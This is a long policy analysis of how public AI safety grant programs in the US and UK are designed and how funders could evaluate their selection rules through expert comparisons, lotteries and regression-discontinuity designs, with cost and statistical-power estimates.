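An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A funder has supported ten projects for three years and can renew three. It has citation counts for each paper, and it has asked four experts, two from each of two rival schools of thought, to compare the projects in pairs. For each pair, the experts read summaries of the results, without names or citation counts, and say which result was more valuable. Ten projects make 45 pairs, so the four experts make 180 comparisons, with each project appearing in 36.

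| Project | Papers | Mean citations per paper | Most cited paper | Comparisons won, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. New benchmark | 2 | **80** | 90 | 11 |
| B. Survey of the field | 1 | **75** | 75 | 6 |
| C. Interpretability tool | 10 | 30 | **240** | 22 |
| D. Defence against jailbreaks | 3 | **50** | 60 | 14 |
| E. Proofs about debate | 2 | 10 | 12 | **27** |
| F. Test for deception, released as code | 0 | 0 | 0 | **30** |
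| G. Monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 40 | **130** | **26** |
| H. Failed replication | 1 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| I. Audits of released models | 5 | 25 | **110** | 17 |
| J. Variations on fine-tuning | 6 | 15 | 20 | 8 |

A funder that ranked projects by mean citations would renew A, B and D. If it ranked them by their best single result, measured by the most cited paper, it would renew C, G and I. The experts would renew E, F and G. Only G appears on two lists, and no project appears on all three.

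Using the mean lowers C's score because C published nine minor papers alongside a major one, so a team that knew the rule would publish less. Using the best single result fits the upper-tail argument, but one lucky paper can decide the score. Only the experts credited F, whose test never became a paper.

Expert comparisons still reflect the disagreement between schools. Suppose the two experts from one school preferred E in all 18 of their comparisons, and the two from the other school preferred it in only 9 of theirs. If only the second school's experts had judged, E could easily have lost its renewal to C. Reporting results by school would at least show the funder that E's place depends on which experts it asked.

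With more projects, experts can compare a random sample of the pairs. The funder then estimates a strength *s* for each project, choosing the values that best fit the comparisons under the assumption that

chance that project *i* beats project *j* = *s*<sub>i</sub> / (*s*<sub>i</sub> + *s*<sub>j</sub>)

A funder that picked its measure after seeing the table could justify renewing almost any of the ten, so it has to choose the measure in advance.

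### Measures at one, three and seven years

The scheme below assumes a program that makes about 40 grants and keeps in touch with the 40 applicants who came closest to winning one.

| When | What to measure | What to use it for |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Whether outsiders can run the code or follow the proofs; whom the team hired; what the rejected applicants did | Finding stalled projects and estimating additionality |
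| Three years | Paired comparisons of funded and unfunded projects by experts from rival schools; benchmark gains with the model held constant; where trainees now work | Judging the program |
| Seven years | Which results people still use; confirmed adoption; citation rank within topic and year, including citations from other fields; detailed histories of the best few projects | Checking the earlier judgements and justifying the budget |

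The objection to the one-year measures is that they reward visible activity. A theorist who has spent a year on a hard proof may have nothing to show, while a team using an AI system can produce working code in a week. Manso's theory also implies that researchers will avoid exploring if they can lose their funding over an early failure. The funder should therefore use these measures to decide where to offer help, and stop a grant at this stage only for misconduct or danger.

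Current fashions may influence experts who judge projects after three years. Highly novel papers do worst in citations at about this point, and experts may be no better at recognising their value this early. Hiding names will also often fail, because people in the field recognise one another's projects. Cost is a weaker objection. If each of the 80 projects appears in 20 pairwise comparisons, the experts make 800 judgements. At 20 minutes each and $100 an hour, that comes to about $27,000, or 0.3% of a $10 million program.

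Seven-year results come too late for most decisions, because the staff who chose the grants will have left and the AI systems the projects studied will be long out of date. They may also come too early for moderately novel work, which took nine years to pull ahead in the 2001 papers. They are still worth collecting, because they are the only evidence of whether the experts' comparisons at three years predicted anything. If those comparisons did not, the funder should stop using them to judge its programs.

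## How public AI safety programs have worked so far

Government grant programs for AI safety are too new to judge on seven years of results. The oldest of the five described here was opened by NSF in February 2023, and the other four are British. No funder appears to have published a comparison of its grantees with the applicants it rejected, so the only known result for most programs is a list of projects. But the funders have published many of their rules and timetables.

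| Program | Money | Who chose | Planned wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million planned, up to $1.5 million each | NSF staff, advised by outside reviewers | About six months |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | About £4 million, up to £200,000 each | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | — |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 each | AISI | 8–10 weeks |
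| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | A program director at ARIA | — |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million, usually £50,000 to £1 million each | Expert reviewers, a moderation board and the co-funders | 8–10 weeks |

### NSF and the safety of machines that learn

NSF ran its program with Open Philanthropy and a closely linked foundation, Good Ventures. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned about 18 awards over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned budget. NSF barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or writers of support letters. The donors still influenced the subject, since NSF based the program's objective on goals it shared with them.

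NSF required applicants to define precisely what it would mean for their system to be safe, state the conditions under which the definition would hold, and plan a test of it. Because research on only some topics could meet these requirements, NSF avoided much of the field's disagreement about standards. An engineer can meet them for a self-driving car, because everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, but failure is much harder to define for a chatbot that might be deceiving its supervisors.

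The winners reflect this. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 first-round projects. Only two are about systems that generate text or other content, while most are about robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). NSF's reviewers could probably agree on such proposals more easily than AI safety reviewers usually can, but the program funded little work on the questions that divide the field. The choice of topics may also reflect timing, since NSF issued the call only three months after ChatGPT's release.

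Two of NSF's exclusions show how much a funder's definition of safety affects what it funds. NSF refused proposals that would make a system safer only by improving its ordinary performance, which is a sensible guard against safetywashing. It also refused research on protecting systems from attackers, which AISI's Challenge Fund welcomes, so a new defence against jailbreaks would have counted as safety research for AISI but not for NSF.

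NSF planned to call the program a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems were safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. An evaluator would struggle to apply this test because it has no date or measure. The first round was also small, equal to less than 1.6% of what NSF now invests in AI research each year. NSF's *Super Intelligence* reports that this investment is over $700 million a year and calls the work "super intelligence" research under an executive order of September 2026. A second deadline followed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

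### What NSF's 2026 reforms change

NSF does not appear to have opened a successor, and the reforms it announced in September and October 2026 concern science in general, so they affect AI safety researchers indirectly. In a memo titled *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, the agency's acting director announced that NSF is merging its funding calls into fewer, simpler ones (Stone, 2026). Safety researchers will therefore probably compete in a broad computing call, without the exclusions that kept ordinary performance research out of the earlier program.

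Other NSF changes would suit AI safety research well. NSF will let more researchers request awards of five years or longer, and it included this option in the 12 calls, worth over $1.5 billion, that it released in August. It will expand grants that have applications of a few pages and rapid decisions, and it will try golden tickets and distributed review. It also plans more grants that pay out as researchers reach milestones. Stone promises that for these grants NSF will specify "the objective, never the method". That would help AI safety teams, whose methods can go out of date within months, but people must first agree on the objective.

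Political control of grants is a bigger threat. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed letting political appointees approve grants and letting agencies end active grants at any time if their priorities changed. NSF planned to adopt such rules but backed away in November (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). Grants from the archived safety program could last up to four years, so some may run until 2028. A team that could lose its funding at any time would be unwise to start with the experiment most likely to fail.

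The same worry applies to NSF's new Office of Metascience, which NSF announced on October 8 to test new methods of review and funding. Mary Feeney, a former director of NSF's program for research on science itself, told Zhang (2026, *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*) that such an office has to be independent, trusted, and free of any political agenda.

### Small British grants and one large bet

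AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on what could go wrong as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets come to depend on AI. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports a total of about £4 million and a maximum grant of £200,000. Twenty maximum grants would come to exactly £4 million, so the reported total may be an upper limit rather than the amount AISI paid.

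The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 and was open to universities and non-profits worldwide. In AISI's *Grants*, the institute promised to answer a short first application within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks improving the proposal with the applicant, and decide within four weeks of receiving the full version. These periods ran from each applicant's own submission, so applicants didn't have to wait for a common deadline.

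AISI also asked Challenge Fund applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders state this condition so openly. But applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet it, as Fast Grants winners did, so AISI would learn more by asking which other funders were considering the project and what the team would do if all those funders refused.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is larger and much more concentrated. It pays teams to develop a way of proving that an AI system is safe to use for a given job. Engineers first write a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, called a world model, and then a specification of what must and must not happen there. Finally, an AI system supplies a proof that its actions would meet the specification, in a form that a simple program can check. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the program's current aim as using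 fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems this way.

Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote such a proof, which is a great attraction. But the proof is only as good as the world model. If a model of a power grid left out one kind of failure, a valid proof could still give a false sense of security. ARIA hedges within this approach by paying many theory teams, some led by independent researchers, to try different kinds of mathematics. Most of those teams will fail together, though, if nobody can describe real systems accurately enough. This is a reasonable bet for one agency when others in the same country are funding different approaches, but it would be a poor design for a country's only program.

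ARIA marks each theory team as active or closed. Several are closed, but readers can't tell from the label alone whether a team finished its work or ARIA stopped it early. ARIA could explain each closure in a sentence, which would take almost no effort and would show outsiders how it handles failure.

### Eight hundred applications in six weeks

The Alignment Project is the best documented of the British programs. AISI opened it on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later. The project funds research on stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or on designing systems that do not attempt them.

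Applicants had six weeks to submit a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications.

The short form saved applicants a lot of work. If it took two days and a full proposal took another 15, the 800 applicants would have spent about 3,100 days in total, compared with 13,600 if everyone had written both.

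The drawback is that AISI made most of its choices on very little text. It rejected about 87% of applicants at the first stage and only 41% of those who remained. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team) but not how many people would read each form. AISI planned to announce the results a week after the deadline. If one person spent 20 minutes on each form, 800 forms would take 267 hours, or a full working week for seven people.

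The quality of the shortlist depends heavily on how many readers assess each form. If a single reader has a reliability of 0.2, as found among many grant reviewers, and quality and errors follow bell curves, a shortlist of 101 chosen by one reader per form would include only about 37% of the 60 best proposals. With three readers per form, it would include about 54%. Both figures may be too low, because open calls attract many weak applications, which are easier to sort. Still, a second reader for every form would probably have improved the final choice more than extra care at the second stage, when the other 700 had already been rejected.

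AISI's timetable was ambitious for a government.

| Step | Date | Weeks after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage results (planned) | 17 September 2025 | 1 |
| Full applications due (planned) | 15 October 2025 | 5 |
| Decisions (planned) | 5–19 November 2025 | 8–10 |
| Public announcement of the winners (actual) | 20 February 2026 | 23 |

Ministers announced the awards at the AI Impact Summit in India, three months after the last planned decision date. The actual delay may have been shorter, because AISI could have told the winners privately before the summit. The coalition also announced an extra £12 million, which may have taken time to arrange. Even counting up to the public announcement, AISI took under seven months from call to award, compared with about ten for an ordinary NSF grant.

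### Help from the funder's own researchers

Each shortlisted applicant worked for about four weeks with a "Research Sponsor", who helped them improve the plan, the budget and the case for the project's importance. This support is unusual and promising. AISI had invited people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, and a good economist or mathematician may have a valuable method but only a vague idea of which safety problem it could solve. Four weeks with an expert is an inexpensive way to narrow the gap between an applicant's existing research and alignment, and in Myers's study that kind of gap mattered much more to scientists than money.

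The winners include people from outside the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, for instance to decide what a system should remember or forget about its users. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should follow a known probability distribution, which might make models easier to steer towards safe behaviour.

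Both projects might count as new entry into the field, but the physicists' project shows how hard that is to judge, because Silverstein had already helped develop the training method. Part of the plan is to test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies would pay for that work themselves, so the case for public money depends on the part about steering.

Sponsors can also do harm. If they share a school of thought, they may steer every proposal towards what that school finds persuasive, and a strong sponsor can make a weak applicant look good. AISI addressed the sponsors' conflict of interest by giving the final assessment to a panel independent of the assigned sponsors. It could also show the panel the original short form alongside the finished proposal.

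Another overlap, involving the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, needed more explanation. He founded LawZero, the non-profit behind the first winning project that AISI described. He also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Neither AISI's announcement nor the government's explained the board's role in selection or whether Bengio stayed out of that decision. There may be nothing wrong, since such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but any of the 740 rejected applicants could reasonably ask. A published record of who stepped aside from which decision would answer them.

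### Monthly payment and the freedom to fail

AISI pays Alignment Project grantees monthly in arrears, after they submit reports based on milestones. It will consider one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. The Challenge Fund has the same payment terms.

These payment terms protect taxpayers. AISI funds teams in eight countries, some in young organisations, and would struggle to recover a large advance from a team that collapsed. Because it pays in arrears, it can never lose much more than the cost of a month or two of work.

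Grantees paid monthly in arrears have to cover their own costs until the money arrives. If the £27 million was spread over 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000, or £25,000 a month over 18 months. If AISI took a month to check each report and pay, a team would need £50,000 of its own. A university could easily cover that, but a three-person non-profit might have to borrow or decide not to apply. The government would then miss some of the people whom private funders also find hard to reach. If every payment needs a report, AISI would also have to read 720 reports a year from the 60 projects.

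Milestones do more damage to research whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose a theorist promises to prove by month six that a supervision method works, and finds in month three that it fails. That result is useful, perhaps the most useful the project could have produced, but it is not the one promised. At the end of each project, AISI checks whether the team has achieved "all agreed outcomes", so a sensible applicant will agree only to outcomes that are nearly certain. HHMI was lenient at the first review to prevent this.

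AISI can fix much of this without giving up its checks. It already sets each project's review schedule separately, so it could accept a milestone such as "run the test and publish the result", which a team meets whether or not its idea works. The sponsor could approve a replacement when a new AI model makes a milestone pointless. Paying small organisations a quarter in advance would put perhaps £75,000 at risk on an average grant, which seems worth risking to let them compete with universities.

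### What AI companies bring, and what they might want

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back it, but the announcements do not include how much they contributed. At the average award, OpenAI's money would pay for 12 projects. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33, so the later donors nearly doubled what AISI could fund. Amazon also provides computing power for experiments that few universities could afford.

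Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, argues that alignment needs independent teams to test different assumptions and approaches. This is a good argument for the grants, but the teams' independence depends on the rules. One troubling AISI rule lets each funder in the coalition "review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could therefore back general theory and avoid projects that might reflect badly on its products. It is unclear whether any company has scored applications, and OpenAI's backing became public only when the winners were announced.

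Because there are 16 backers, a project that one company dislikes can still get money from the others. Company money can also indirectly help research critical of AI companies. If OpenAI pays for 12 uncontroversial projects that the government would otherwise have funded, the government can spend the savings on 12 that OpenAI would never choose. But this works only if officials are willing to fund those projects, and AISI has reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. For example, AISI's *The Alignment Project* advertises "priority access to top models" to the staff it hopes to recruit.

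NSF handled the problem better by keeping its donors out of proposals and using its own review. Its donors also had much less at stake, since Open Philanthropy did not sell the systems that grantees would study. A public funder that takes companies' money should keep them out of selection, pool their contributions, and publish what each one gave. Some companies might then give less. Without OpenAI's contribution, the Alignment Project would have funded 48 projects instead of 60, which is a significant loss but still a substantial program.

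### The second round and the new £120 million

When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it promised to open another round that summer. In March it still expected to, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August its website said, without giving a reason, that AISI was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The reversal hurt people who had relied on the promise. Forty-one shortlisted applicants had spent weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor but did not win funding. They had some of the best-prepared unfunded proposals in the field and lost the obvious place to resubmit them. The reversal hurt newcomers more, because a mathematician who spent the spring learning about alignment for a summer deadline may go back to mathematics.

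Two months later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (24 October 2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million, over four times the size of the Alignment Project. The Treasury says the money will pay for testing and research, including tests of new AI systems, and for developing technical standards. It does not mention grants to outside researchers or say how many years the money must last. The package does include a £25 million challenge fund open to outside applicants, but it is aimed at British companies and others working on AI and cybersecurity.

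Spending the money inside the institute has advantages. AISI has over 100 technical staff, who can use models that most academics cannot, start a new test without waiting for a funding call, a review panel and a contract, and keep dangerous findings secret. But they are civil servants who depend on companies for access to models and on ministers for their budget, so they cannot replace researchers who are free to criticise both. They also do not train doctoral students.

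The same package makes the government more dependent on the companies. It gives £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price. A lab that builds its methods around two companies' models will also find it awkward to report that those models are unsafe.

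AISI may still use some of its £120 million for outside grants. A tenth of that total would pay for about 27 projects of the Alignment Project's average size. The institute could start with the 41 proposals that its sponsors have already helped to improve.

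## How a funding program can test its own rules

Comparing the Alignment Project's 60 winners with the 41 applicants AISI shortlisted and then turned down would not by itself show what the funding achieved, because AISI picked the winners for proposals it thought were better. If the winners do better work over the next three years, the money might be the reason, or AISI might have recognised the stronger teams.

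A funder needs to separate these explanations because they bear on different decisions. Knowing how a grant affects its recipient helps the funder decide how much to spend, and knowing whether one selection rule picks better work than another helps it decide how to use reviewers' time. Some study designs can show only one of these.

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Draw lots among fundable proposals, then compare winners with losers | What a grant does for applicants in the draw |
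| Compare applicants just above and just below the funding line (regression discontinuity) | What a grant does for borderline applicants |
| Assign proposals at random to two selection rules, then compare the projects that each rule funds | Which rule picks better work |
| Apply a second rule on paper only (a shadow experiment) | How the choices would differ, but not which are better |

### Eighty-eight researchers in New Zealand

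New Zealand's Health Research Council draws lots among shortlisted applicants for its Explorer Grants, so winners and losers differ only by chance. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024). Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited at 1.06 times the rate of losers (0.79 to 1.43).

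These intervals are too wide to show whether the grants worked. Winning might have cut a researcher's output of papers by a third or raised it by 39%. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, the Oxford health economics centre where he works. The results are also compatible with more favourable estimates from another New Zealand fund. In *The effect of public funding on research output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2018) used that fund's panel rankings to adjust for selection and found that funding was associated with 6–15% more publications.

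Because the losers could look for money elsewhere, the trial measured how much winning added to what these researchers would have done anyway, which is what a public funder most needs to know. But the trial needed many more researchers.

### Applicants on either side of the line

Most funders have never awarded grants by lottery, but many have old review scores that they can use for a regression discontinuity. *Research Grants and Independent Scientific Contributions* (Bajgar and Karapetyan, 2025) compared Czech medical projects that won grants between 2015 and 2019 with projects that just missed. A grant led to about two more papers over five years, an increase of 17%. Papers with the grantee as first or last author, which usually signals a major contribution, rose by 1.8, or 40%. Nearly all the extra papers were therefore the grantee's own work, and counting every paper with the grantee's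 name on it made the percentage effect look less than half as large.

The New Zealand trial would have needed about 970 researchers, eleven times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17% rise. This is a rough estimate based on the width of its interval.

The effect of winning a grant on applicants near the funding cutoff varies between programs. IZA, an economics institute, describes a study of European Research Council grants that found no significant positive effect for these applicants. Strong applicants who narrowly miss a prestigious European grant may find other funding more easily than Czech medical researchers do.

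Finding no effect at the funding threshold also would not prove that a grant competition is useless. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a threshold can be valuable because of what people do to reach it, even if crossing it changes nothing. For example, grant applicants might run a pilot study to improve their chances. Applicants just above and just below the threshold have all made that effort, so comparing them does not measure its value.

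A regression discontinuity needs more applicants than a random draw to reach the same precision, which is a practical problem for a small program. Funded applicants all have higher scores than unfunded ones, so the analyst has to separate the effect of the money from the differences in results that the scores already predict. If scores follow a bell curve and results rise with them in a straight line, a program that funds 60 of 101 finalists needs about 2.7 times as many applicants. The method also needs a firm cut-off, which is hard to find where a board and several co-funders influence the final choice.

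### If AISI had drawn lots

Suppose AISI had instead drawn its 60 winners at random from the 101 finalists. The smallest effect it could expect to detect, in standard deviations of whatever it measured, is

2.8 × √(1/*n*<sub>f</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>u</sub>)

where *n*<sub>f</sub> and *n*<sub>u</sub> are the numbers of funded and unfunded applicants. The 2.8 combines two conventional choices. A result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one so extreme less than 5% of the time, which contributes 1.96, and the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power), which contributes 0.84. With 60 and 41, the answer is about 0.57.

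That is a large effect. Experts comparing the work of a random winner with that of a random loser would have to prefer the winner's about 66% of the time. Errors in their ratings would weaken the test further. If half of the variation in ratings were error, the true difference would have to be 0.80 standard deviations. For comparison, winners in Austria's 1000 Ideas program combined fields more unusually than rejected applicants did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. AISI would need 12 rounds to detect an effect that small.

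| Pool | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 60 | 41 | 0.57 |
| Two rounds | 120 | 82 | 0.40 |
| Three countries, one round each | 180 | 123 | 0.33 |
| Four rounds | 240 | 164 | 0.28 |
| Ten rounds | 600 | 410 | 0.18 |

Large schemes can reach this precision much sooner. The British Academy made 244 small grants from more than 1,200 applications in its 2025–26 round. If 60% of applicants passed the quality threshold, as in earlier rounds, that one draw could detect an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. However, a grant of up to £10,000 may well have a smaller effect.

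AI safety funders would do better to pool trial results across countries than across years. A grant to study language models in 2026 and one in 2030 would pay for very different work, and their average effect might not help funders decide what to support in 2031. To pool results across countries, funders must agree on what to measure and when. Stafford (2025), in *Randomisation in funding allocation*, describes a network of 18 partners, run from the Research on Research Institute, that is developing a standard set of outcomes for such trials. The analysis should still compare each funder's winners with its own rejected applicants, since one country's applicants may be stronger than another's.

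The choice of outcome can matter more than pooling. AISI could probably find out from a single round whether the proposed research would have happened without the grant, because the answer is yes or no and the expected difference between winners and losers is large. With 60 winners and 41 losers, it could detect a gap of about 28 percentage points. If 95% of winners and only 31% of losers did the work, it could estimate the 64-point gap to within about 15 points. That would be far better evidence than asking grantees whether they would have done the work anyway.

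### Why comparing two rules takes longer

*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) estimates how large and how long a trial comparing a lottery with a committee would need to be. In its hypothetical example, a British health research program randomly assigns fundable proposals to a lottery or a committee, then compares how much the funded studies benefit patients. The trial would need 264 funded studies to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which means 1,320 proposals if a fifth are funded. With 180 suitable proposals a year, the funder would need 7.3 years to allocate the grants and another ten to see the benefit to patients.

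An AI safety funder could use an earlier outcome, such as expert comparisons after three years, but it would still have too few grants to test whether a panel chooses better than a lottery. Suppose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3 with later results. The top-scoring 60 of 101 proposals would then be only about 0.2 standard deviations better, on average, than 60 drawn at random. If AISI split its shortlist in half, let a panel choose 30 winners from one half and drew 30 at random from the other, it could detect only a difference of 0.72 standard deviations or more, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take more than 13 rounds.

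AISI could learn much more from the same number of grants by scoring all 101 proposals, drawing the 60 winners at random and later checking whether the higher-scored winners had done better. It would need only about 85 funded projects to detect a correlation of 0.3 between scores and outcomes, so two rounds would be enough. A random draw includes low-scoring finalists as well as high-scoring ones, which avoids the range restriction that weakens most studies of review scores. AISI could also use the same results to test other rules, such as ranking by the highest single score.

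This would show whether scores identify projects that go well, but not whether they identify projects that need the money, since a high-scoring team might have succeeded without a grant. To find that out, the funder would have to check whether the gap in outcomes between funded and unfunded projects widens as scores rise, which takes a much larger sample.

### Tests that fit a small program

Testing the review process is easier than testing the funded research because there are more cases to study. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a call with 100 applications, each with three investigators and four reviews, and a 10% success rate. A study of applicants' views would have 300 cases and a study of reviewers' consistency would have 400, but a study of the funded research would have ten.

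The table gives the cost of some tests for a program the size of the Alignment Project, with 800 short applications and 101 finalists. Reviewer time is costed at £100 an hour.

| Test | What the funder does | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Double review | A second reader scores 160 of the short forms without seeing the first score | £5,300 |
| Form length | Three extra reviewers spend 15 minutes each on a one-page summary of every finalist's plan | £7,600 |
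| Decision time | Staff process the short forms in random order and answer each applicant at once | Very little |
| Draw near the line | The funder draws ten grants from the 20 proposals closest to the funding line | Very little |
| Follow-up | Each of the 41 unfunded finalists gets £200 for a short report after three years | £8,200 |

Double review is the best place to start, because the funder gets a result within weeks. If two readers' scores have a true correlation of 0.2, the funder could estimate it to be between about 0.05 and 0.35 by double-reviewing 160 forms. It could then work out how many readers it needs. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that in the unit's trial of distributed review, reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Both figures imply a reliability of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, which is typical of grant review.

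Longer proposals may add little to a panel's judgement. In one trial listed in Innovation Growth Lab's database, a random half of panellists saw only a CV and a one-paragraph summary, while the rest saw a CV and the full proposal. The two groups ranked the applicants similarly. But a panel that relies on CVs will judge newcomers poorly, and they make up much of the AI safety field. A funder that repeats the trial should therefore also hide the CVs from some reviewers.

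The test of decision time could show whether applicants who wait longer are more likely to take another job or drop the project. With 400 applicants in each half of the queue, the funder could detect a difference of 10 percentage points. A few extra weeks of waiting may have a smaller effect than that, so the test would be more useful in a program whose decisions take months.

A single draw among 20 borderline proposals is far too small to show anything, but after five rounds the funder would have 50 winners and 50 losers to compare, which would give about as much information as one draw from the whole shortlist. Either design depends on unfunded applicants replying to follow-up. If only 20 of the 41 replied, the smallest effect AISI could detect would rise from 0.57 to 0.72 standard deviations. Those with results to report would also probably be more likely to reply, which could bias the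 comparison.

A shadow experiment takes only an analyst's time. Suppose 40 of the 101 finalists belong to one school of thought. A random draw of 60 winners would include about 24 of them on average, and between 19 and 28 in about 95% of draws. If the panel picked 32 of them, chance would be a poor explanation. Their proposals might have been better, but the funder would have reason to check.

The priced tests would cost about £21,000. Expert comparisons of all 101 projects, with each project in 20 pairs, would add about £34,000, bringing the total to 0.2% of the Alignment Project's budget. Stafford and colleagues guess that a full trial comparing a lottery with a committee might cost £1 million, not counting the grants. British researchers could get outside funding for a smaller trial. According to the University of Cambridge's *Metascience research grants round 2*, UKRI pays 80% of the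 cost of projects on better ways to run research, up to a total of £250,000, or £350,000 with an international partner.

### Fairness to applicants

Near the funding line, the case against rejecting good proposals by chance in order to learn something is weak, though many people will think it wrong. AISI had to reject 41 finalists anyway, and another panel would probably have rejected a somewhat different 41.

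This objection is stronger against a draw from the whole shortlist, which could reject the best proposal of the round. Under the earlier assumption about review scores, such a draw would also make the average funded project about 0.2 standard deviations worse. A funder could instead let its panel award 40 grants outright and draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 61 finalists. The smallest detectable effect would then rise from 0.57 to 0.76 standard deviations. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a program that has to defend each award, provided it runs enough rounds to recover the lost precision.

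Applicants' views on funding lotteries depend partly on how they fared. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants. Randomisation was acceptable to 18 of the 23 who had won the draw, three of the five who had lost it, and 21 of the 48 whom the panel had rejected. None of the five who lost the draw wanted randomisation for other types of grant. The groups are small, but a funder should not assume that applicants will welcome a draw for awards worth hundreds of thousands of pounds.

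The funder should announce any draw before people apply. Stafford and colleagues warn that some applicants may then go elsewhere, which would change the pool the trial is meant to study. They also list possible harms that a trial should measure, including worse applications and stigma for people who win by luck. Keeping the draw secret would avoid some of these problems, but a public funder could not defend that to a rejected applicant who found out.

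Merle Jacob, who reviewed the article by Stafford and colleagues, objects that randomised trials of funding are "a solution in search of a problem". This is a fair criticism of a funder that runs a lottery because lotteries are fashionable. But a funder that suspects its readers are rejecting good newcomers at the first stage already has a problem, and can examine it directly with double review.

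### Funders that already run trials

The British government has gone furthest in testing its own funding rules. Its Metascience Unit runs randomised trials, shadow experiments and pilots on UKRI's grant processes, and has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*. After the unit's trial of distributed review, the government decided to extend the method to every UKRI research council, as RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* reports. The trial could influence policy quickly because it measured how long the process took, which requires only one funding round. After simulations and trials of lotteries, the unit concluded that the evidence does not show them to be a highly effective tool.

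The British Academy's lottery may eventually show whether grants raise researchers' output, which New Zealand's lottery could not. Barnett and Clarke are working with the Academy on the data, and HERC expects the collaboration to help answer the question.

In the United States, IFP's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) reports that NIH is also setting up an office for economic research on its own funding. IFP proposes trials of fast grants, golden tickets, longer awards and funding for people. It recommends that agencies build random assignment into the software that handles proposals, so that each later test costs less, and give programs extra money for control groups, so that staff can take part without cutting into their budgets. Both suggestions would also suit an AI safety program.

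A well-run trial can still have no influence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*, US evaluation offices often wrote reports nobody read, partly because Congress had required work that program staff had not asked for. Stafford's network counts a trial as an experiment only if the funder declares the main outcome and the analysis in advance and commits to sharing the results, whatever they are. An AI safety funder could also declare in advance what it will do in response to the result. For instance, before a call opens, its staff could commit to assigning a second reader to every form if the correlation between two readers' scores is below 0.3.
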